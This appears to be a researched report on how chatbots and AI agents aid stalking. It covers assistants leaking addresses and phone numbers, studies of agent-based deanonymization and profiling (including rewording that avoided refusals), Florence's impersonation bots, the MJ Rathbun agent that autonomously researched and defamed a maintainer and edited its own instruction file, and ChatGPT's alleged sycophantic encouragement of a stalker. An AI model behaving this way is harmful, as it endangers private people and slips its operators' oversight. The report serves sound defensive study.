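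In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. Because the question named nobody, the answers show how the assistants describe their rules more than how they respond to a real name. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else one might find an address. Gemini named several people-search companies. ChatGPT mentioned such companies only as a category, but listed ten when Sherman asked for names. Both added warnings about harassment. An assistant that refuses to provide an address can still tell the user where to buy it. Victims need the same list to have their records removed, so simply banning assistants from naming these companies would be a poor solution.

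A test by the journalist Matt Novak in May 2026 gave nearly the opposite result from Futurism's. He asked five assistants for Matt Novak's phone number. Grok refused repeatedly, even when told it was a matter of life and death, and pointed out that the user was asking for his own number. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini also refused. ChatGPT gave a number that had been Novak's for many years, and then an old home address. Both seem to have come from a public records request that Novak sent to a government agency in 2016, so blocking data brokers would not have kept them out of ChatGPT's answers.

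Grok may have refused because xAI had changed something. But Novak doesn't report asking Grok for an address, and a journalist's case differs from a private person's. Three months earlier, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok had reportedly volunteered the legal name and birthdate of a performer who had kept them private, after which impersonation accounts appeared.

ChatGPT's answer to Novak also conflicts with OpenAI's published rules for its models. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes examples from those rules in which the assistant declines to give out home addresses and personal phone numbers but will share contact details that are general public knowledge.

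In the most recent case, from November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had given out his number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. Nobody was looking for him, and a rule against requests for private numbers would not have helped, since the callers had asked for a shop's number.

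University of Washington researchers are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). Their work may provide more systematic evidence.

### Safeguards at the level of sources

Sherman asks chatbot companies to stop giving out home addresses and to think harder about answers that direct users to brokers. Sherman would prefer regulators to set guidelines, with industry best practices as a second choice. Sherman also criticises the companies for lobbying to keep the right to scrape public records, but doubts that they will stop, because their business depends on scraping.

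The most direct technical measure is to exclude people-search sites from the assistant's search results, whatever reason the user gives, but a complete list of these sites is hard to compile. He and colleagues combined the coverage lists of ten removal services with four state registries and found 2,024 brokers. On average, two services shared only about a fifth of their combined brokers, and 71.7% of the brokers that the services covered were not on any of the state registries. A company could start by excluding the large sites that appear near the top of search results, which would block many records but not all of them.

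The assistant therefore also needs to withhold private home addresses wherever they come from, including those of relatives and of people who share the name. This hinders users with a good reason to ask, such as an executor looking for an heir. The assistant can still offer an office address or help write a message for a mutual acquaintance to pass on. An executor also has other legal ways to find someone, and the delay is a small harm compared with the risk to a person in hiding.

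Opt-outs are supposed to let people remove their information at the source, but they work badly. Van Kempen and colleagues sent 322 deletion requests and 358 opt-out requests to brokers registered in California, in the names of two invented people. Brokers left 70% of the deletion requests unanswered, and 22% demanded proof of identity for an opt-out, which state rules forbid. Three began sending marketing emails to the invented people. The work took two computer science students about 45 hours. Because the people didn't exist, the study measured replies, not deletions. A study by He and colleagues did measure removals, and found that paid services removed an average of 48.2% of the records they identified.

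California has since made the process much easier. *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state privacy regulator CalPrivacy, describes a platform that sends one request to more than 600 brokers and takes less than ten minutes to use. More than 300,000 people had signed up by June (CalPrivacy, 2026). Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August and must delete a person's data again if they reacquire it, although some information is legally exempt, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues thought it was too early to know how well the system worked. The platform accepts only current California residents, which excludes victims who have fled to another state.

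To honour an opt-out, a chatbot company would have to delete its stored copies of a record once the broker has removed the original. It could also take requests directly, including from people without an account. But a list of protected people can expose the people on it. If an assistant reveals most addresses and refuses only for people on the list, a stalker can infer from a refusal that this person has asked for protection. If he supplies an address and the assistant won't discuss it, he may conclude that he has guessed correctly. It is safer for the assistant to refuse to reveal or confirm any private person's address.

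The same is true of address confidentiality programmes, through which many US states give victims of stalking and domestic abuse a substitute address for public records. A private company can still pass a victim's real address to a broker, and a chatbot cannot check who is enrolled because a state could not reasonably publish the list. ChatGPT told Sherman that some people have such protections at the end of an answer about where to find home addresses.

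## Profiling and unmasking people with search agents

Futurism's testers had a name and asked for an address. Some attackers have only a pseudonymous account and want to know who writes it. Others know the person and want to find accounts they keep under another name. Linking a pseudonymous account or text to a real person is called deanonymization. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of Chinese social media, classifies it as a form of doxxing, along with revealing people's locations and exposing intimate or damaging facts about them.

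Someone who has left an abusive partner may seek legal advice or pursue a hobby on a forum under a username the partner has never seen. Such usernames protected people mainly because unmasking them took so much work. In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public film reviews, but their method needed structured data. Identifying someone from ordinary posts took a skilled investigator hours of reading and searching. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how much of this work a search agent can do.

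### From an account to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their writing, and a search agent then tried to identify them from the rest. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

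With an agent on the open web, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The researchers therefore also built a system that works on a fixed set of candidates, in four stages:

- Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and summarises whatever might identify the writer, such as a job, an interest or a fact mentioned in passing.
- Search: the system compares this summary with summaries of all the candidates and keeps the most similar ones.
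- Reason: a model reads this shortlist closely and picks the likeliest match, or none.
- Calibrate: each match gets a confidence score, and the attacker decides how high the score must be before accepting it.

The system names someone only when its confidence score is high enough. Precision is the share of the names given that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom the system names correctly. Requiring a higher score raises precision but lowers recall, because the system gives fewer names.

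In the main test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, its recall was 45.1%. Recall was 0.1% for an adapted version of the 2008 method and 4.4% for the new system without its reasoning stage, so most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist.

A harder task required the system to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, recall was 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

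People who advertise their LinkedIn profiles probably leave more clues than people who are hiding, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for truly pseudonymous accounts. They also tested the agent on 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published the interviews with identifying details removed. The agent attempted the 33 interviews that discussed past research and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, which would mean the agent identified the scientist in at least nine of the 125 interviews. However, they checked the names by hand and had no list of true identities to compare with.

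### The people wrongly named

Suppose someone runs the Hacker News system on 10,000 accounts that each have a true match among the candidates. At 45.1% recall and 99% precision, the system identifies about 4,510 accounts correctly and 46 incorrectly, and returns no name for the other 5,444.

In reality many accounts have no match, because their owners are not among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case, which in simplified notation is:

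precision = pR ÷ (pR + pM + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of accounts that have a match and R is recall. M is the rate at which the system gives a wrong name to an account that has a match, and F is the rate at which it names anybody at all for an account that has none. The example above implies that M is about 0.46%. If F is the same, precision falls quickly as matches become rarer:

| Accounts with a match, out of 10,000 | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
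|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,510 | 46 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 451 | 46 | 91% |
| 100 | 45 | 46 | about 50% |

F is an assumed value, and the true value could well be higher, since there is no correct candidate to outrank the wrong ones. A careful attacker can compensate by accepting only matches with higher confidence. Using another set of Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system could find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But someone who asks a chatbot to identify a single account gets one name without being told how often such matches are wrong.

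Even if a search agent is wrong only 1% of the time, a person it wrongly names may receive threats over posts she never wrote, from people who treat her denial as further proof. She has no easy way to show that an account isn't hers. In January 2026, after a masked immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok to "unmask" him. NPR (2026) reports that the resulting image of a face spread online together with a name. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) established that the images were fake and that the named man, who said he had never been to Minnesota, was not the officer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334*, the false identification allegedly led to harassment and reputational harm for at least two uninvolved men. Grok made up a face, which is a different error from a search agent's bad match, but both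 can have the same consequences for the person wrongly named.

### A profile for less than three dollars

A stalker who knows a victim's name may want to learn more about her life. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a stranger could learn about 30 consenting computer scientists from their full names and an employer or university. The researchers built an agent that searches, records what it finds and uses each new fact to decide where to look next. It also draws conclusions that no single page contains. The researchers ran it with several language models, checked every fact by hand and gave the same task to three doctoral students.

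| Who did the profiling | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile made with Gemini cost less than $3 and contained about six times as many facts as computer science students found. Roughly seven of the facts in the profile were wrong, while the students made no mistakes. The students weren't professional investigators, and counting facts in the smallest possible units probably favours a program that writes everything down. Chen and colleagues call this a worst case because academics have unusually detailed public records.

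The researchers then used the agent to profile 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found an average of 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of its findings. For one participant, it combined individually harmless posts and correctly inferred a weekly travel routine and the location of the family home. A stalker could use that to work out where someone will be next weekend, even if their address appears nowhere online. All the volunteers felt they had no control over this information.

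Chen and colleagues also gave the profiling request directly to ordinary assistants. Without web search, refusal rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V3 to 97% for Qwen3 Coder. With search turned on in the normal chat modes, every model they tested answered every time, but Gemini's separate "deep research" mode refused all the requests.

Part of the drop may occur because a model without search knows nothing about most private people and declines for lack of an answer, which the study counts as a refusal. The finding still means that these models had no effective rule against profiling a named person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to give Futurism a home address, so a developer's safeguards can cover an address but miss a routine that reveals it. Many of the profiles were useless, however. With search on, 71% of GPT-4o's facts were right, compared with only 3% of DeepSeek's. All these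 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Interviews with known answers

In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on text about people whose identities the researchers knew. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves by name on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at identifying details without stating them. The researchers then removed any remaining names and other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones, they did no better than chance.

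Wen and Li asked 15 combinations of models and settings to identify the interviewees. The best five got between 47% and 48% right. Two of the five used open-weight models, which a stalker could run without a company monitoring their use. For the six strongest combinations, between 89% and 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so blocking websites would not have prevented those identifications.

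Success depended heavily on occupation. Average recall for confident answers was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are in public indexes and together may identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

The rate was far lower for real interviews. Wen and Li ran a search agent on all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with ordinary workers. They accepted a match only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four attempts, at least two of them with high confidence. That left 43 matches, or 3.4%. "Verified" here means only that the agent's answers were consistent, since it can make the same mistake three times. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), a related study of the same collection, used a different standard of evidence and counted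 53 matches.

The invented interviews are easier because their subjects all had public pages, and the text came from those pages. The real interviews come closer to what a person with an average online presence faces, although Wen and Li used a small model for this part and a stronger one might have found more. A particular person's risk depends on what she has written and what others have published about her, so neither figure measures it.

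### A stalker who already knows the target

All three experiments model an attacker who is a stranger to the target. They apply most directly to people who want to unmask a critic they have never met, or to a crowd looking for someone to blame. If the attacker is a former partner, the results may be too low in some respects and too high in others.

Lermen and colleagues describe the LinkedIn test, which goes from a known person to an unknown account, as the situation of a stalker targeting a victim. But a former partner starts with far more information than the jobs and schools on a LinkedIn profile. He knows the victim's opinions, her turns of phrase, her illnesses and the story of their relationship. He can also check the results. Among ten accounts that look plausible to a stranger, he may recognise hers at once from an event that only the two of them remember. Because each attempt costs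 a few dollars, he can try every week until she posts something revealing.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers slight evidence that models are better at identifying people when given a specific target. The researchers gave models two tables of ten invented people, one with names or customer codes and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They asked the models either to find anyone who appeared twice or to find a specified person. Specifying the target raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 48% to 72% and that of Claude 4.5 from 92% to 98%, but GPT-5 stayed at 85%. Such small tables are very different from the open web, and the attacker had none of the private knowledge that makes a former partner dangerous.

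On the other hand, many victims have cut down their online presence. A victim who opens a new account to ask one question resembles the Reddit users with a single film in common, of whom the system found 3.1%. Her question might still describe her marriage in enough detail for her former husband to recognize her, even if a stranger could not. None of these studies tested searches by someone who knows the target. Researchers could do so safely by asking pairs of consenting friends or siblings to look for each other's accounts, with and without an agent.

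A stalker's persistence also makes wrong matches more likely. He usually can't know whether his victim has an account on a given forum. If she doesn't, every match is wrong, and the formula's p is zero however good the system is. A jealous man who is convinced she has one may accept the closest candidate and start threatening a stranger. In one of their Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues got much better confidence estimates by comparing thousands of proposed matches with one another, but they note that someone looking for one person can't do this.

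### Refusals and instructions

Developers could train or instruct models to refuse deanonymization. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because an attacker can split the job into steps, such as summarising and ranking, that each look like ordinary work. Tests of instructions seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a system instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks blocked almost nothing at any stage of their agent's work. Ko and colleagues found that an instruction against linking records cut the success rate with a specified target from 85% to 2% for GPT-5 and from 98% to 3% for Claude 4.5.

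The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues' agent passed the model one small processing task at a time, while Ko and colleagues told it openly to find somebody. If so, instructions may work better against stalkers than against researchers. The abusers whom Freed and colleagues called UI-bound use only what is on the screen, and few of them would build a program to disguise their purpose. But some will rephrase a question after a refusal. Lermen writes in the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that agents sometimes refused to help the researchers, but that small changes in wording avoided the refusals.

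Instructions can also make models worse at legitimate work. In the study by Ko and colleagues, the instruction lowered Claude 4.5's task completion rate from 99% to 45%, but GPT-5's only from 87% to 82%. Models also sometimes linked records when nobody had asked them to. Given a harmless question about the two tables, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77% of the time without the instruction and 7% with it. A developer who acts only on suspicious requests would miss these cases.

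Wen and Li tested a privacy instruction on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. The instruction reduced average accuracy from 75% to 22%, though some models stopped naming people altogether and others barely changed. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details, which could be enough for the user to finish the search alone. In 37% of these answers, the name had already appeared in the model's search results, so a product that shows users its sources could still reveal it.

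A safeguard for search agents has to cover the results an agent collects and the links it displays, as well as its final answer. It should also assess the whole task, because searches for a woman's workplace, relatives, hobbies and old usernames can together build a profile even if each search looks harmless.

### Protecting the text and the sources

Other proposals would reduce the data that agents can find. Lermen and colleagues want social platforms to limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures should hinder someone who wants to compare 89,000 accounts, but they would do little against someone who copies a few posts from one forum into a chatbot.

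Chen and colleagues ask schools, employers and other publishers to remove hidden data from photos and documents, stop linking people's profiles automatically and leave full names out of notices that don't need them. These measures help with material that a victim didn't publish and can't delete. The researchers also used their agent's reports to help volunteers request removals, and some sites complied. Planting hidden instructions or false facts on one's own page to confuse an agent failed almost completely in their tests.

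Removing names from a text is weak protection. After Wen and Li applied a standard masking program, at least one model still identified 85% of the 143 subjects. Li and colleagues had better results with AURA, a system that finds revealing details and rewrites them in vaguer terms. In tests on their 53 identifiable interviews, agents still identified 26 to 40 interviewees after name masking, depending on the model, but only zero to seven after the most thorough AURA rewriting. The rewritten text kept roughly three-quarters of the information the researchers had measured.

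AURA is for organisations that publish research data, but a similar tool could warn a forum user that her post reveals too much. It would have to account for readers who know her, because changing "nurse" to "health worker" may stop a stranger from identifying her but not a man who recognises the argument she is describing. Lermen suggests that users ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from their posts. This is sound advice, but a victim who follows it may have to leave out the details that would get her a useful answer.

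### Uses that a ban would stop

A general ban on researching people would affect many users who mean no harm. Journalists trace the owners of fake accounts and companies. Businesses check future partners' records for fraud or undisclosed interests. A harassment victim may want to know who is behind an anonymous account that threatens her, which is as much deanonymization as her stalker's search for her.

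Due diligence is the easiest of these to protect. It starts from a known name and concerns someone's business conduct, so an agent can search company registers, court judgments and professional histories without working out where the person lives or which forums they use. Much journalism is similar, because it deals with organisations and people in public roles. A rule that blocks certain results about private people, such as home locations, daily routines and links to pseudonymous accounts, would not affect most of this work. For investigations that do need to unmask a private person, a developer could give vetted newsrooms wider access and record its use, although a vetted investigator can also be an abusive partner.

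Tracing a harasser is harder to allow, because the model can't tell whether the user is the victim or the stalker. A stalker can present himself as the victim, and may sincerely believe it. A real victim could also accuse an innocent person if the agent names the wrong one, or provoke the harasser by confronting him. An assistant can instead help her save the messages, set out a timeline and write to the platform or the police, who can sometimes obtain account records that identify the harasser. Refusing to trace him does hurt victims whose reports the police have ignored, but an agent that unmasks anonymous accounts for them will also unmask victims' accounts for stalkers.

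## Chatbots that impersonate or attack a victim: the Florence case

James Florence, an information technology worker in Massachusetts, used chatbots to give out information about women he harassed. He knew the women personally, so he already had plenty of the information that a search agent would collect. At least three of the chatbots posed as a professor he had been harassing for years and could give strangers her home address.

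### Ten years of harassment

The most reliable account is the *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which the prosecution and defence filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts and which Florence admits is true. It covers seven victims, including the professor, whom he harassed from January 2014 to September 2024. In 2017 he posted an advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from her. He later used several fake Twitter accounts to tag her real one in abusive posts, until she deleted hers. By February 2023 he was publishing fabricated nude images of her alongside her driving licence, phone number and home address, with captions urging people to share them. Strangers then wrote to her, threatening to show the images to her colleagues and students unless she sent them sexual pictures.

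He posted 128 images of her a total of 687 times in just over a year, according to court records from the time of his arrest that 404 Media quotes in *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*.

Much of Florence's abuse did not require AI. He was putting victims' faces on other women's bodies by 2011. He also broke into accounts, stole clothing and had a data aggregation website notify him when the personal details of two of the women changed.

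Florence built the chatbots late in the harassment, between about September 2023 and July 2024, on two platforms that let users design a character for other people to talk to. According to the affidavit that 404 Media quotes, he gave them the professor's date of birth, address, job and hobbies, and facts about her family. If a user asked where she lived, a bot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

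The affidavit bases this example on the platform's records and a conversation with an administrator. The agreed statement likewise describes only what the bot "could" answer, and doesn't report that any stranger got the address this way. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women, reports that strangers pulled into the professor's driveway because of the bots, but the District Court statement mentions no visits. The professor's address had also been online for months before the first bot appeared, so a visitor could have found it elsewhere. The case shows that Florence built bots capable of sending strangers to her door, but not how much the bots added to the harm he was already doing.

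Federal agents arrested him in September 2024. In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, which agents had found on a hard drive. On 23 July 2025 Judge Richard Stearns sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). Prosecutors dealt with the chatbots under the existing federal stalking law, using the part that covers emotional distress, which carries up to five years per count. Because the sentence covers all eight counts, it does not show how a court would punish someone for the chatbots alone.

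### How a bot differs from a fake profile

Abusers can impersonate victims without a chatbot. In another case, an affidavit reported by Boston 25 News (2026) describes a Twitter account that copied a woman's way of speaking and had been impersonating her for about a year when she discovered it. Someone had to write each of those posts. With a character bot, the abuser writes one description, and the bot then replies to whatever anyone says to it, at any hour. It can continue even after his arrest if the platform leaves it up.

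The people talking to the bot may not know they are part of the abuse. Users of these platforms expect fiction, so a man who asks a bot for its address may assume the answer is made up. Another may think the woman created the bot herself and that the invitation is real. If he goes to her home, he will believe he is welcome, and the police may find no connection between him and the abuser. An abuser who gets a new girlfriend to send messages for him, as in some of the cases Freed and colleagues heard about, has to persuade her first, but with a bot he can recruit strangers he never meets.

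The victim can photograph a public post, but she can't see these conversations. She may learn about a bot only when someone contacts her, and she can't tell how many others have talked to it. Another of Florence's victims, whom he impersonated through fake accounts, became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had spoken to her online.

Bots also raise a legal difficulty that did not arise in this case because of Florence's long record. The federal offence requires a course of conduct, and someone who sets up one bot and never touches it again has arguably done a single thing, even if the bot holds hundreds of conversations. Prosecutors would have an easier case if that person had updated the bot or made a second one.

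### Published bots and private assistants

McGlynn and colleagues separate character platforms, where users create and share personas, from general assistants such as ChatGPT. An assistant's answer normally goes only to the person who asked, and reaches the victim if that person sends it or acts on it, though Grok answers questions publicly on X. Florence also had a general assistant in his Snapchat account. Its avatar closely resembled the professor, but the filing doesn't suggest that it talked to anyone else.

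A published bot is more dangerous than a private one, but the platform can check it more easily. An employee of one technology company told McGlynn and colleagues that the company treats what users type to its chatbot as private and scans it only for child sexual abuse material, not for other violations. There are good privacy reasons for this, but they hardly apply to a persona that a user has submitted for strangers to talk to, because the platform can review the persona's description without reading anyone's conversations.

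A written rule is not enough to prevent abuse. 404 Media reports that one of the platforms Florence used advertises unfiltered sexual chat but says it bans images of real people, including people the user knows personally. The company did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

Removing a bot from one site may not get rid of it either. McGlynn and colleagues describe "character cards", small files that hold a bot's personality and style of speech. People make them on one platform, share them on others and run them with any compatible model. Nothing in the court filing suggests that anyone copied Florence's bots, but a victim who gets the original deleted would have no way to check for copies.

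### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

An AI agent can search, write and publish without waiting for somebody to start a conversation, as Florence's bots had to. In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Willison (2026), a software developer who noted the incident on 12 February, also concluded that the account belonged to an agent.

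In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires a human who can show they understand any new code. The agent then researched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised but left the post online.

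This was targeted harassment, not stalking. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He writes that he knew the writer was an agent and not an obsessive person who might come after him, and he had already removed his details from data brokers. He was also able to spend hours that day drafting a public reply. A woman with a violent former partner who found an anonymous attack on herself would have much more reason to be afraid, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

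The post still persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

### What the operator did

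The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One garbled sentence in the statement, read literally, says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but a "not" is probably missing. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

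A text file defined the agent's personality. It contained instructions to hold strong opinions, call things out, not back down when right and not be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack critics. The agent could edit this file, so the operator may not have written all of it. The operator claimed not to know when two of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh considers three explanations:

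| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions to attack | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, and later apologised |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator could send it messages throughout, stayed anonymous and waited days to come forward |
| A person wrote the post while posing as an agent | 5% | Nobody had reported an attack like this before, and people had posed as agents elsewhere |

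The account's activity records are strong evidence against the last explanation. They show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the post appearing eight hours in. They are much weaker evidence about whether the operator was involved, because one short message telling the agent to retaliate would have left the same pattern. The agent's full logs might settle that question, but Shambaugh has only the record of what the agent did in public.

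The answer matters for liability because the federal stalking law requires intent. An operator who ordered the attack meant to harass someone, but one who didn't know about it probably lacked the required intent, no matter how careless it was to leave such an agent unattended.

### Volume and persistence

In Shambaugh's case, one agent attacked one man while its operator paid little attention. The larger fears are predictions. Shambaugh thinks one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. McGlynn and colleagues expect that agents could gather information about a woman and run a coordinated campaign against her without a human directing each step. Their example of a real attack by an agent is Shambaugh's case, and neither account describes a stalker who has run such a campaign.

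A stalker could direct many messages at a single victim. Florence used 62 accounts over 16 years, or about four a year. An agent that could open accounts and send email might create that many far more quickly and write in a different voice from each. Websites' sign-up checks and spam filters would stop some of these accounts and emails. But blocking senders one at a time, often a victim's first defence, would still take her more effort than the stalker would need to replace them.

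Agents could also keep a campaign going after a person would have stopped. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had it schedule its own reminders to look for mentions and respond to them. A stalker could use the same routine to react to everything a victim posts. Some stalkers, including many incompetent suitors, give up after a firm warning, but their agent might carry on if they forgot to switch it off.

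Harassment can already continue after the harasser stops taking part, even without an agent. Florence went into custody in September 2024. Some of his fake accounts were still public the following February, and when he was sentenced in July, many of his victims were still receiving threatening messages from strangers who had seen his posts.

### Checks, removal and traceable operators

Character platforms should check personas for contact details before publishing them. This is much easier than deciding whether a character represents a real person, since people share names and users may have good reasons to make bots of historical figures or politicians. A fictional character rarely needs a working phone number or a full street address, so a platform could reject any persona that contains one and stop its bots from giving them out in conversation. This would have blocked the most dangerous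 feature of Florence's bots. Platforms would still need to act on complaints, because the check would not catch a bot that only named a woman's employer.

Platforms have to remove these bots quickly and accept requests from people who have never used the platform. According to the District Court statement, Twitter refused a request to take down an account in which Florence impersonated one of his victims, and the account was still public in February 2025. Legal duties to remove intimate images may not cover a bot that produces only text. The platform should take the bot offline at once but keep a copy and the creator's account records, since investigators used such records in Florence's case. It is harder to decide whether the platform should also warn people who talked to the bot. A warning might stop someone who planned to visit the woman, but it would also confirm to everyone else that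 she and her address are real.

Shambaugh wants rules requiring agents to be identified as AI, making their operators liable and allowing others to trace who owns them. He also wants platforms to be obliged to enforce these rules. A website could require whoever connects an agent to verify their identity, and disclose it only in response to a legal order. Making operators' names public would expose them to harassment, and Shambaugh withheld clues about the location of MJ Rathbun's operator because he didn't want a witch hunt. Traceability will work best against careless operators, since a determined stalker can pass an agent off as an ordinary user. A single AI company also can't easily spot the problem from its own logs, because an operator can switch between models from several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, so that no one company sees everything the agent is doing.

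Agent software could also require the operator's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named private person. A stalker running the software on his own computer could remove this check. But the check would stop an agent from attacking someone unsupervised, and an operator who approved a post could not later deny knowing about it.

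## Encouragement of a stalker: the Dadig case

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from a Pittsburgh suburb, talked to ChatGPT about his life while he was stalking women. He called it his "therapist" and "best friend", and prosecutors allege that he took its replies as encouragement to keep stalking them.

### The charges and the sentence

A federal grand jury indicted Dadig in December 2025 on 14 counts. AllSides' *Did ChatGPT Encourage a Violent Stalker?* (2025) lists five of cyberstalking, six of interstate stalking and three of interstate threats. The charges concerned 11 women from Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), Dadig saw himself as a social media influencer, and much of what he posted was about wanting to find a wife. He turned up uninvited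 at women's homes and workplaces, followed them from work, tried to get them fired and published their photos, names and locations. He also talked about breaking their jaws and fingers.

Two of the women obtained protection orders, and he breached both. When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another. One woman left her home and worked fewer hours because she was afraid he would appear, according to the indictment as reported by Court Watch, a site that covers court filings.

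Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office release *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He faced up to 55 years in prison, but the local news site TribLive reported that sentencing guidelines called for 41 to 51 months. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

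The plea establishes that he stalked these women, but it leaves open what ChatGPT told him and how much difference that made, because the offences don't depend on either.

### What ChatGPT allegedly told him

Much of what prosecutors wrote about ChatGPT repeats Dadig's own statements, many of them from his podcast. The wording in Court Watch and in Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* helps separate his claims from the rest.

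| Alleged reply | Basis |
|---|---|
| His podcast was creating "haters", which meant money | Dadig's claim |
| People were "organizing around your name", which made him relevant | Dadig's claim |
| He should keep messaging women and go where the "wife type" gathers | Dadig's claim |
| God's plan was for him to build a "platform", and the "haters" were sharpening him | Dadig's claim in Court Watch's account; Ward attributes it to investigators |
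| His future wife would be fit, and he might meet her at a gym | Prosecutors describe the exchange without attributing it to him |

Rolling Stone also reported on screenshots of Dadig's conversations with ChatGPT. These are better evidence of the chatbot's wording than his retelling on a podcast, though screenshots can leave out earlier messages. Dadig may have exaggerated to impress his audience, but he was praising ChatGPT on his podcast before his federal arrest, so he wasn't inventing an excuse for a court.

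None of these replies told him to threaten or follow anyone. Suggesting a gym as a place to meet a partner is ordinary dating advice, and it became dangerous only because of what Dadig was doing in gyms. The remarks about "haters" are harder to defend. Other people use complaints, bans and court orders to tell a stalker to stop, and a man who takes complaints as a sign of success has little reason to listen. Prosecutors wrote that Dadig "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior", which describes how he understood the replies. If he never mentioned the protection orders, ChatGPT may have been answering what looked like a podcaster's questions about his critics.

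### How training produces agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from the way developers train assistants. The assistant writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People often prefer an answer that takes their side, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

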